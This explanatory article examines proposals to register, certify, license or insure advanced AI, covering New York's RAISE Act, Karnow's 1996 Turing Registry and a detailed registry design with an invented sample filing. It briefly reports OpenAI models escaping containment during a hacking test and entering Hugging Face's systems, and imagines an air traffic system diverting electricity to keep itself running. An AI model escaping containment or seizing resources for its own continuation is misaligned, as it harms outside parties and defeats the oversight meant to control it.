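# A Turing Registry or licensing body for advanced AI, and the case against a new agency

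## Registering, certifying and licensing AI systems: what the terms mean

Proposals to register or license artificial intelligence address whether a company must notify some outside body, meet its standards or get its permission before training or releasing a very capable AI model, and which body that should be. In 1996 the lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry" that would certify intelligent programs and compensate people they harmed, but most of the proposals now under debate came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They range from requiring developers to send a form to a government office to banning the release of any advanced model without official approval. As of early December 2026, no US statute licensed frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed lighter laws, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious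 bills in Congress, one of which would require approval before release.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at least as capable as the best models of its time. Because that standard moves every few months, legislators usually tie it to a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. They measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert.

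Suppose a company called Alder trains a model, Alder One, with 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. That gives 6 × (8 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under New York's threshold. But the New York State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). If Alder uses another 10²⁵ operations for those, the total reaches 1.06 × 10²⁶ and Alder One is a frontier model. A frontier developer whose yearly revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. With revenue of $2 billion a year, Alder would be one.

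A threshold of this kind is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) describes a registry that she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in July 2023. Its starting threshold was just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available. They set the threshold where the government's knowledge ended and did not claim that risk began there.

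### What each rule lets an authority do

Registration is a duty to tell an authority that a system or developer exists and to supply specified facts. The authority has no power to refuse registration. In Hadfield's version, Alder would report how much computation and data it used, the model's parameter count, the sources of the data, the safety tests it ran and what it knows of the model's abilities and risks, but it would not have to pass a test. The government would keep the file confidential and could penalize Alder for fraud or omissions. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) distinguish registration from disclosure by who receives the information, which is the government for registration and the public for disclosure.

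New York will have a narrower register from January 2027. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The rule is worded like a license requirement, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the section gives the office no ground for rejecting a complete one. Alder would renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the facts changed, and pay a share of the office's costs. Failure to file can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.02% of Alder's revenue, though other penalties may also apply.

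A register can also have much more force than this. Hadfield would make commercial buyers liable to penalties if they didn't check that a model's registration was valid. Their software could perhaps do this automatically each time it called on the model. If officials then suspended the registration, Alder's sales would stop. Such a registry could not keep Alder One off the market at the start, but it could remove the model later, which is one of the main powers of a licensing authority. The label on a statute therefore doesn't reliably show what powers it grants. American pesticide makers, for example, "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, which can refuse them.

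Certification is a statement by an examiner that a system met a stated standard. It may be voluntary or compulsory, and the examiner may be public or private. Alder would give the examiner access to Alder One, and the examiner would test, for instance, whether the model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Alder would then receive a certificate or a list of failures. Under a voluntary scheme, it could release the model anyway and explain the missing certificate to customers and insurers. If the law makes the certificate a condition of sale, Alder is in much the same position as a license applicant, except that the examiner applies a fixed standard and has less room for judgment.

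In an audit, an independent examiner checks whether a developer or its system complies with regulations, a standard or the developer's own stated practices. Alder's auditor might come once a year, read the test records, question the staff and write a report while Alder One stayed on sale. The consequences of a bad report depend on other laws. Illinois now requires audits under a law the governor signed on July 6, 2026. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes annual third-party audits of the safety practices behind frontier models. A yearly audit of practices does not by itself amount to licensing, because the developer still decides whether to release a system. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) makes the law sound more like licensing, because it summarizes it as forcing the largest companies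 to prove their systems safe before the public gets them.

Companies can also promise to have their systems audited. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

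Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it. The authority can usually attach conditions and revoke the permission. Alder would apply, submit its evidence and wait, earning nothing from Alder One in the meantime. The authority could refuse, or could allow the model only on conditions, such as Alder keeping its parameters on its own servers. The clearest difference from registration is that an unlicensed model stays off the market while officials delay or have doubts, whereas a registered model stays on it.

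Liability does not require a regulator. After a harm has happened and someone has sued, a court orders whoever is responsible to pay for it. Alder could release Alder One without telling anybody, and the prospect of damages would be its only legal reason to be careful. Alder might not be the one to pay, though. Guha and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the company that built a model or the company that uses it should be liable for the results. New York City chose the user in one case, when it made employers responsible for bias audits of hiring software.

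Real proposals mix these tools. Guha and colleagues classify a 2023 framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley as both registration and licensing, and say their own categories are approximate.

### Who or what the rule covers

Suppose a software firm builds a hospital scheduling product on Alder One, and one hospital runs 300 copies of it as agents. An agent is a program that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with little supervision. A rule could cover Alder, Alder One, the scheduling product or each of the 300 agents. The first two choices put the duty to comply on Alder, the third on the software firm, and the last probably on the hospital.

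Much of American law already regulates by product. Medical devices and cars have their own registers, and until 2022 most AI came inside a product of this kind with a known maker. A general-purpose model has no single use for a regulator to examine, which is why Hadfield compares it to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the appliances that run on it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models and uses. New York combines the two approaches. The computation behind a model determines whether its developer comes under the Act, and the developer's revenue determines the extent of its obligations. In 2023, Microsoft suggested licensing both large models and the data centers that host them.

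Registering agents would serve a different purpose from registering models. If one of the hospital's agents orders supplies and nobody pays, the supplier needs a name and an address to sue. Company registers provide these for corporations, and Hadfield wants an equivalent for agents that act in markets on their own. The supplier could use such a register only if it were public, whereas her register of models would be open only to the government.

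### When the duty applies

A duty can begin when training starts, when the developer first uses the model internally, when it releases the model, or after something goes wrong. The RAISE Act imposes duties at all four points but doesn't require permission at any of them. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run in which it intends to use enough computation to cross the Act's threshold, so Alder's plan to add reinforcement learning would bring it under the Act before it had used that much. While Alder used the model internally, it would have to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. It would have to publish a transparency report before or when it released the model. After a critical safety incident, such as losing control of the model and someone being injured as a result, Alder would have 72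 hours to report it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would also have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Whether a license requirement covers a developer's internal use of a model depends on how it defines deployment. In the New York text, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. If a license were required only for that, Alder could run Alder One inside the company indefinitely, including to build the model's successor. Of the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment, while the MONITOR Act would require approval for release.

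### Who could hold the power

Legislators could give the work to an independent commission, whose members usually serve fixed terms and decide by vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, is one example. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a new commission to license large digital platforms. An office inside an existing department is quicker to set up, because the department already has a budget, lawyers and a head. New York put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, and all three federal bills would place a regulator in the Commerce Department. Both forms are dedicated agencies, meaning public bodies created mainly to regulate AI.

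Existing regulators could also act together, each within its own field. Guha and colleagues list eight federal bodies that already deal with AI, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for hiring. A new agency would have to coordinate with these bodies or take over some of their powers. But none of the listed fields covers general-purpose models themselves, so someone would still have to decide who examines a model such as Alder One before anyone builds a product on it.

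The last possibility is an industry body under government supervision. American brokerage firms fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for them under SEC oversight. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a related scheme in which the government licenses competing private regulators and each developer must choose one. Private bodies can pay for technical staff whom a government would struggle to hire, but their closeness to the industry increases the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

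### How much power, and in whose hands

Debates about AI regulation often combine two separate questions: how much power government should have over AI, and whether a new agency should hold it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the work by Guha and colleagues, lists a dedicated agency among the requirements of a licensing regime. Someone does have to run a new licensing regime, but an existing agency could do it. The FDA, for example, already reviews medical devices containing AI before they go on sale. Guha and colleagues also found proposals for an AI "superregulator" in all four of the categories they studied, including plain disclosure, so calls for a new agency don't come only from people who want licenses.

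California and New York come close to a natural experiment in creating a new office to oversee AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports from developers. The law firm Jones Walker notes that California gave oversight to its existing Office of Emergency Services, while New York created a new office. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach of California's law, SB 53, as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while officials check their claims.

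| | Developers must report | Developers need permission |
|---|---|---|
| Existing body | California's Office of Emergency Services, under SB 53 | The FDA, for many medical devices that contain AI |
| New body | New York's AI office in the Department of Financial Services, under the RAISE Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, under the proposed MONITOR Act |

A registry could later become a licensing body. Hadfield hopes that a registry would become the "seed crystal" of whatever regulators the evidence later supports, and a legislature that had already paid for the staff and files would find it easier to add the power to refuse approval. That is an argument for starting with a registry if the eventual goal is licensing, though opponents of licensing can see it as a reason to resist one.

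## The Turing Registry proposed by Curtis Karnow in 1996

Curtis Karnow, a former federal prosecutor who practiced computer law in San Francisco, presented an early version of his proposal in August 1995 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. In the full version, *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, Karnow (1996) predicted that within about a decade businesses would hand real decisions to intelligent programs, that some of those decisions would do serious damage, and that judges would find nobody they could fairly order to pay for it. He proposed a body that would examine programs in advance, charge their developers premiums, and pay for the damage regardless of who was at fault.

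### Why Karnow expected the courts to fail

Tort law is the branch of civil law that makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. A plaintiff has to prove that an act was both a cause in fact and a proximate cause of the injury. An act is a cause in fact if the injury would not have happened without it. Every accident has countless causes in fact, so courts select the ones that should carry legal responsibility, the proximate causes, mostly by asking whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. If a match burns down an ordinary factory, everyone blames the match. Karnow imagines a factory that has safely tested billions of matches in a room full of inert gas, until oxygen leaks in and the building explodes. The match is still a cause in fact, but most people would now blame the leak.

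An unforeseeable event can also release a careless person from liability. Suppose a contractor builds a weak foundation, and an earthquake shakes loose a brick that kills a pedestrian. If the court thinks nobody could have expected the earthquake, the contractor may owe nothing. Strict liability, under which a defendant can be liable without having been careless, does not solve this problem, because the plaintiff still has to prove causation.

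Karnow's main example is Alef, an imaginary air traffic control system. It consists of many small programs, written by aircraft makers, pilots and Alef's own programs, that run in cockpits, control towers, satellites and airport vehicles. The programs constantly join and leave the system and modify one another, so Alef may send the same flight by different routes on different days. Alef might treat a jet's sudden loss of height as a sign of fuel trouble when the jet had just had a near miss with another plane. It might also register that collision warnings go off long before any collision, and begin to route planes closer to obstacles.

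If people die as a result, Karnow thinks no lawsuit would succeed. No programmer did anything that specifically led to the error. The programs have no money and no legal standing, and the combination that produced the error may have lasted only a moment. He concludes that courts should treat Alef's mistake like unexpected fog or a storm, for which no person is responsible. Engineers could add a fixed rule against each mistake, but only after learning of it, and with enough of these rules Alef would lose the flexibility that made it useful.

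This argument proves less than Karnow claims. By his own account, liability depends on whether the defendant should have foreseen the type of harm, and a collision is the most obvious harm an air traffic system could do. A court could hold Alef's operator responsible without knowing which program misread which signal. Karnow also describes how courts came to hold bartenders liable for drunk drivers and landlords for some crimes on their premises, so judges can extend foreseeability when they want to. His argument is stronger for damage that has little to do with a program's task, such as Alef diverting electricity from nearby homes to keep itself running.

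Plaintiffs have found plenty of defendants. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites figures showing that the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim. But most of the disputes the report describes involve a known company and its own product, not many programs from different makers. Karnow's problem may become more common as agents from many firms begin to deal with one another. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, an Insurance Business article that draws on an interview with the law professor Anat Lior, identifies foreseeability and causation as the two parts of tort law still under strain.

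### From submission to payment

Karnow explains his scheme with the example of a travel-agent program that learns its owner's habits and books flights and hotels by dealing with the airlines' and hotels' own software. Its developer first submits it to the registry. Examiners ask whether it contains a virus, how likely it is to deal with programs outside the travel business, how well it responds to remote instructions, how quickly it shuts itself down after entering another network, and which decisions it can make alone. They estimate the program's overall risk without trying to predict particular mistakes, much as a life insurer estimates the risk of an applicant's death without knowing the date.

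The registry then quotes a premium. More creative and adaptable programs cost more to certify because, as Karnow puts it, "High intelligence correlates with high risk". The premium also depends on the systems a program could reach, so one with possible access to a nuclear plant's controls would cost far more to certify than one that could only reserve hotel rooms. Once the developer pays, the registry inserts an encrypted certificate into the program. Airlines and hotels check for the certificate and admit only programs that have one.

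Suppose an agent reserves five floors of a hotel over Christmas, just to be safe. The registry compensates the hotel if it finds that a certified program was a cause in fact, without requiring proximate cause or proof that the developer was careless. If Alef held a certificate and flew a plane into a mountain, the registry would pay without working out which of Alef's programs was responsible. It might refuse to pay a business that kept no backups or had poor security, since the promise of compensation could otherwise make the business careless.

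The registry amounts to voluntary certification combined with no-fault insurance. But if every airline and hotel turned away uncertified programs, the developer of a travel-booking program would need certification as much as if it were a legal requirement. The registry would also have a good reason to examine programs properly, because it would pay for the damage done by any program it had wrongly passed. Many certifiers lack that incentive. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the private certifiers now under discussion, and proposes mandatory insurance to address this.

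### The name and the Turing test

Despite its name, the registry would not give programs the Turing test, in which a machine passes if human judges cannot tell its side of a conversation from a person's. None of the examiners' questions concerns conversation. Karnow says in a footnote that he took the name from William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*. In the same footnote, he describes the Turing test as a separate matter and notes how little agreement there is on whether it means anything. A writer for Robohub, a robotics website, proposes a different scheme for certifying robots that perform legal acts, with preconditions that include ">turing", which presumably means passing the test.

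Descriptions of Karnow's registry as a government agency are also wrong. He writes of "Turing or its competitors", and a government agency would not normally have competitors. He suggests combining the skills of insurance companies, software testers and firms that authenticate data, and he expects that a developer whose program failed might sue the registry for illegal restraint of trade. He says he is offering a technological mechanism, not a new legal model. Karnow calls his scheme "a form of insurance", but not in the traditional sense, because ordinary policies depend on proximate cause. These policies exclude some kinds of loss, so insurers and customers go to court over which cause counts.

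The idea of a government registry more likely comes from Gibson's novel. *Turing Police* (Pesce, 2026) opens with the scene in which officers arrest a hacker named Case for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". Gibson's Registry keeps track of artificial intelligences, and his Turing Police use force to stop anyone from making them more powerful. Lawyers still refer to the novel. Schnader (2019), for example, begins a law-journal article with Gibson's vision of disembodied intelligences whose human loyalties are hard to establish. Specialists in insurance law have kept closer to Karnow's meaning, and Anat Lior (2022) lists the Turing Registry under "Current Suggestions for Insuring AI". None of these works shows anyone turning Karnow's private registry into a public one. They suggest at most that writers who start from Gibson tend to imagine a state body, because his registry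 has police.

### What the premiums would have to cover

Karnow gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a registry covers 1,000 agents, and each has a 1-in-500 chance every year of causing a $200,000 loss. The average yearly loss per agent is $200,000 ÷ 500, or $400, so the registry has to charge at least $400 per agent before its own expenses. At that rate it collects $400,000 a year and expects to pay for two losses. If the agents fail independently, more than five losses will occur in only about one year in sixty. A reserve of $600,000 on top of the premiums would cover five.

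Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same base model, and that a flaw in the model makes them all fail together. If the chance of this is 1 in 500 a year, the average annual loss is still $400 per agent. But if they do fail, the registry owes $200 million, which is 500 years of premiums at $400,000 a year. It would have to keep that $200 million available at all times. If investors wanted 5% a year to guarantee the money, the registry would have to pay them $10 million a year, or $10,000 per agent, which is 25 times the original premium.

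This was a smaller concern in 1996, because Karnow expected agents to come from many authors. He did suggest a registry could limit its payments per agent, per site or per event. In the invented case, a limit of $2 million per event would probably keep the registry in business, but each victim would get $2,000 for a $200,000 loss.

Insurers now regard shared models as one of the main obstacles to insuring AI. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *Innovating Liability* (Lior, 2023) lists three factors that predict whether insurers will cover a new technology: the prospect of profit, present and expected regulation, and the possibility that one event will trigger many policies at once. A registry covering products built on a handful of models would do badly on the third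 factor.

### The limits Karnow admitted

Karnow concedes that his registry would not prevent every lawsuit. A hotel could sue if the registry refused to pay, though he thinks this would be an ordinary contract dispute, much simpler than tracing the cause of an accident. A site could still sue a programmer who had built an agent to do damage. People outside the system are a harder problem because they would have no agreement with the registry. They might include residents of a neighborhood that Alef took electricity from or sent planes low over. Karnow expects such gaps to shrink as more of the physical world comes under computer control. The registry would also have to decide which losses to cover, since a crash can lower the share price of a company that makes radar parts. He thinks it would probably pay only for immediate effects.

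He also admits that checking software is difficult, and leaves the solution to engineers. He thinks the registry needs only to estimate the likelihood of dangerous behavior over the long run. Insurers struggle to do even this. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that underwriters cannot evaluate the most advanced models, partly because developers restrict access and partly because public benchmarks are too easy. Insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes standard technology policies with an AI clause added. Their premiums depend on the customer's revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, and not on the model's intelligence, which was the basis of Karnow's premium.

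The last difficulty is recognizing a certified program after it has changed, which Karnow compares to nailing Jell-O to a wall. Programs rewrite themselves and send pieces of themselves to other computers, and a perfect copy looks the same as the original. The program that causes an accident may share little code with the one the examiners saw.

Karnow proposed tagging messages instead of programs. The registry would certify only programs that attach an encrypted tag to every message they send, and other systems would reject any message without one. A hotel's computer would not have to identify which version of a travel agent program was contacting it, or even where one program ended and another began. Karnow borrowed the idea from biological viruses, which can mutate enough to escape the immune system while part of their genetic sequence stays the same.

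Tags would help the registry establish that a certified program was involved in an accident. They would not show that the program still behaved as it had during the examination, so an agent could become much more dangerous and keep both its tag and its old premium. Developers now also modify and combine models, which makes identification even harder. Tags also would not stop a program that broke into a site. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped through an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. A rule that sites must refuse untagged messages would not have kept out an intruder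 that could get around the check, though a fund for victims outside the system might have compensated Hugging Face.

### Whether insurance can do a regulator's work

Karnow's registry is an early version of what lawyers call regulation by insurance, in which insurers make their customers safer by charging more for risk and attaching conditions to coverage. Lior writes that British fire insurers at first lost money on the factories of the Industrial Revolution because they had set their prices for smaller workshops. They then collected better information, changed their premiums and came to influence the design and materials of mills. A Turing Registry might learn the same way if its early losses were small enough to survive.

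Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS reports a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, made few serious demands on their customers' security, and arguably helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) uses documented successes and failures to work out when insurance reduces harm overall, even though insured people tend to take less care. The cyber insurers had no good way to inspect their customers' systems. Karnow's examiners would start with better access, but they would still need informative tests.

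Lior accepts much of Karnow's aim but rejects building a new scheme for AI. She argues that regulators and insurers lack the knowledge, money and time to create one before AI becomes part of ordinary business. Existing policies cover most of the activities that AI will take over. If a robot replaces a security guard and runs over a child, for instance, the business probably has insurance against injuries caused by its guards. Lior would adapt such policies and extend existing no-fault schemes, as Britain did in 2018 when it applied its car insurance system to automated vehicles.

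Lior and Karnow also disagree about tort law. Karnow wanted insurance to take over where tort law had failed. Lior thinks liability insurance depends on liability rules, because a business that nobody can sue has little reason to buy a policy. She considers strict liability the best way to give insurers influence over AI companies. Karnow relied instead on airlines and hotels refusing uncertified programs. Some demand of this kind exists. LawAI, a legal research institute, attributes the boom in AI insurance start-ups to business customers who don't know whether to trust young AI companies and want safety certificates or proof of insurance. But this works only for harm that customers care about, and a hotel has no commercial reason to demand protection for its neighbors.

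Other writers have kept the idea of a fund but changed who runs it or pays for it. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes "AI guarantee schemes" modeled on those that protect the financial system. The schemes, funded at least in part by the AI industry, would compensate people whose lawsuits had little chance because the harm was unforeseeable or the case too costly. Ordinary tort law would still handle other cases. Trout (2024) would go further by requiring developers of models above a set threshold to join a government program and pay fees based on risk. Of these proposals, this is the closest to a public version of Karnow's registry. The government could set the fees directly, without relying on insurers to pass the incentives on.

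Many scholars want AI companies to be strictly liable because victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026), a law professor at New York University, objects to the cost. Many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance, and if the company's insurer covers the same injury, the public pays for two policies, the second through higher prices. Strict liability would greatly increase this overlap, and victims as a group would lose unless the gain in safety was worth more than the extra cost. The objection also applies to a no-fault registry that covered, say, the passengers on a plane guided by Alef. It matters less for victims without insurance, or for losses that a victim's own policy excludes.

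### What insurers cover now

Most existing business policies don't mention AI, and insurers and customers generally assume that these policies cover it. Insurers call this silent coverage and have been preparing to end it. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions during the year. State insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to a news report that CSIS cites. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose coverage merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. In July the organization that drafts the standard wording confirmed it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

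Insurers do not always use approved exclusions. AIG obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to apply it. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of coverage and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. The sponsor of the CSIS report, the nonprofit Fathom, has a stake in the answer because it promotes the licensed private verifiers that the report recommends. Both sides agree that silent coverage exists today and that explicit coverage is small.

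Some policies that explicitly cover AI resemble parts of Karnow's scheme. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, insures customers for up to $50 million if their AI agents meet its safety standard, and outside examiners test the agents every quarter. The reinsurer Munich Re agrees on an accuracy or error rate with a customer and pays if the AI system does worse. Nobody has to prove why the system failed, which is close to Karnow's payment without fault. Coverage is small compared with the largest claims. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

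CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered compensation system in case one model fails everywhere. Insurers or developers would pay for the first losses, an industry fund for the next, and the federal government only for what remained. The proposal is modeled on the American law for nuclear accidents. A Turing Registry would need similar backing, and would then no longer be wholly private.

### Gibson's registry in June 2026

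Mark Pesce, a technologist and writer, thinks that governments have begun to build the registry in Gibson's novel. His evidence comes from one week in June 2026. On June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5, an Anthropic model already on sale. The week ended with a closed meeting at the G7 summit, where the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind presented initial proposals for an American-led coalition to govern frontier models. Pesce sees the controls as Gibson's police and the proposals as the beginnings of the registry, and he thinks the police came first because governments were acting in a crisis. Nothing in his account corresponds to Karnow's premiums or compensation. His comparison also makes the June proposals sound more settled than they were, since a proposal at a closed meeting does not create an institution.

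Pesce expects three classes of model: unregulated ones that run on phones, regulated ones, and restricted ones available to very few people. He doubts that the boundaries will hold. Developers can improve a weak model with a harness, software that lets it use tools and try a task repeatedly. They can also combine models. Pesce cites OpenRouter's product Fusion, which joined Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and scored better than Fable 5 alone. Combining two models that a regulator had separately approved could likewise produce a system that it would have restricted. Pesce expects regulators to discourage such techniques and possibly ban them, and warns that proving that their systems are still in the permitted class may cost businesses more than they save by using AI.

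## The case for a government registry without licensing

Running a government registry of AI models would require much less knowledge than running Karnow's scheme. His examiners had to estimate how dangerous a program was and put a price on the danger. Registry officials would only have to learn that a model exists, who owns it and what its developer knows about it. Supporters think a government needs these facts before it can sensibly choose any other policy, such as licensing models, funding research on them or leaving them alone. They also think companies could supply the facts cheaply.

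Hadfield takes the central idea, legibility, from James Scott, who studied how states came to know their own populations. China's Qin dynasty began imposing legal surnames in the 4th century BCE, and European states did so much later, partly to identify people for taxation. Governments now register companies, land, cars and pesticides. Frontier models are harder for a government to study than most of these. A car regulator can buy a car and crash it, and many inventors must publish how their inventions work to get a patent. But AI developers keep their methods as trade secrets, few outsiders can afford to reproduce a frontier model, and scientists cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do.

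A legislature could set up a registry without first deciding how dangerous AI is, and might later use the registry's contents to help decide. Hadfield notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI threatens human existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, finds the idea ridiculous.

### The 2023 proposal

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed the registry outlined in the first section. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly founded a technology publishing company. The three wanted each country to have such a registry, with a threshold based on both model size and capabilities. Developers would describe their models without handing over the models or the training data, and officials could publish information that was not a trade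 secret.

The proposal does not need a new agency. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first. Commerce already handles technology standards and export controls. The three authors thought existing laws might allow some progress before Congress passed a new one.

It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold. The 2023 version of the proposal applied the ban on use to companies, individuals and governments, while Hadfield's 2026 version would penalize only commercial buyers. A developer that deceived the registry would at least lose its registration, and with it the right to sell the model.

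Hadfield and colleagues also expect registration to separate honest developers from dishonest ones, since a company that avoids such a simple duty may deserve a closer look. This is one of their weaker arguments. A registry contains nothing about a company that never registers, so someone else has to notice it. Buyers who check registrations might notice, but not when a group builds a model for its own use and has no buyers.

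The authors also think it undemocratic for executives, who have a legal duty to shareholders, to be the only people who know enough to decide how quickly such a technology spreads. Two of the three authors have had ties to companies that would have to register. Hadfield had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018, and Cuéllar later joined Anthropic.

### The Convergence Analysis design

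*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a report from the AI research group Convergence Analysis, is the fullest plan for such a registry. It specifies the thresholds, fields, deadlines and penalties. Hadfield is one of its authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so the report develops the 2023 proposal and is not independent support for it.

The design rules out licensing and mandatory standards. Its proponents think these tools suit mature industries, where regulators know which precautions work. Safety tests for AI were still immature in 2024, so a government that made them compulsory would have been enforcing rules whose effects it did not understand. The registry would therefore collect mainly information that developers already had.

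A developer would have to register a model that met any one of four conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data
- at least 10¹² active parameters, meaning those the model uses at a given moment
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the model was trained mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or hacking, or had shown that it made work in such a field easier for newcomers

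The thresholds were set to exclude every model released before 2024. Whether such thresholds catch the right models is a separate problem.

Developers would register before public release and check their entries twice a year. To limit the paperwork, they could group similar models into families and submit a full entry only for a version that exceeded the family's most capable member by, say, 20% in size, computation or data. Taken literally, this rule would let a company double its training computation in five versions without passing the 20% threshold, by increasing it 15% each time (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). The proposal would also require a new entry after two or three years, which limits the problem, and measuring growth from the last full entry would solve it.

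Fines would be a percentage of a company's yearly revenue or a fixed daily amount. McKernon and colleagues expect the main pressure to comply to come from business customers, who would have to confirm that a model was registered. The public could search for a model by name and see only whether it was registered. McKernon and colleagues want the government to run the registry itself and outsource very little, because they expect the staff to become the state's AI experts. They point out that investigators of Boeing's recent crashes and technical failures criticized an arrangement that let the company certify some of its own work.

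### A sample entry

This is roughly what Alder would file for Alder One under the Convergence Analysis design. The details are invented.

| Field | Alder's entry | Government decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, address, tax number, emergency phone number | Whom to call during an incident, or sue after it |
| Model | Alder One, version 1, on sale since March | Which products a warning or order should cover |
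| Openness | Weights (the trained parameters) kept private | Whether a later recall could work |
| Size | 800 billion parameters, all active | Whether smaller models are catching up and the threshold should fall |
| Computation | 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training | Whether the duty to register applies |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens of text, code and images; no biological data | Whether biosecurity officials should take a closer look |
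| Architecture | Transformer (the standard design for language models), with layer types and number | Whether comparisons with other models' size and computation are fair |
| Hardware | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, rented from one cloud company | Whether export controls on chips need changing |
| Security | Encrypted weights, 40 staff with access | Whether to offer or require help against foreign spies |
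| Test results | Gave amateurs some help with two of twelve steps toward a biological weapon | Whether a specialist agency should run its own tests |
| Uses | Writing, programming, office agents | Which existing regulators to inform |
| Monitoring | Automatic detection of misuse, with stated triggers for calling the authorities | Whether incident-reporting rules are needed |

Officials could check some fields against others. If Alder trained the model for 90 days and ran its chips at 40% of their theoretical speed, the hardware figure implies about 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations, which matches the computation field. But the design allows a 10% error in the computation figure. Alder One is only 6% above the threshold, so Alder could report 9.6 × 10²⁵, stay within the permitted error and appear exempt.

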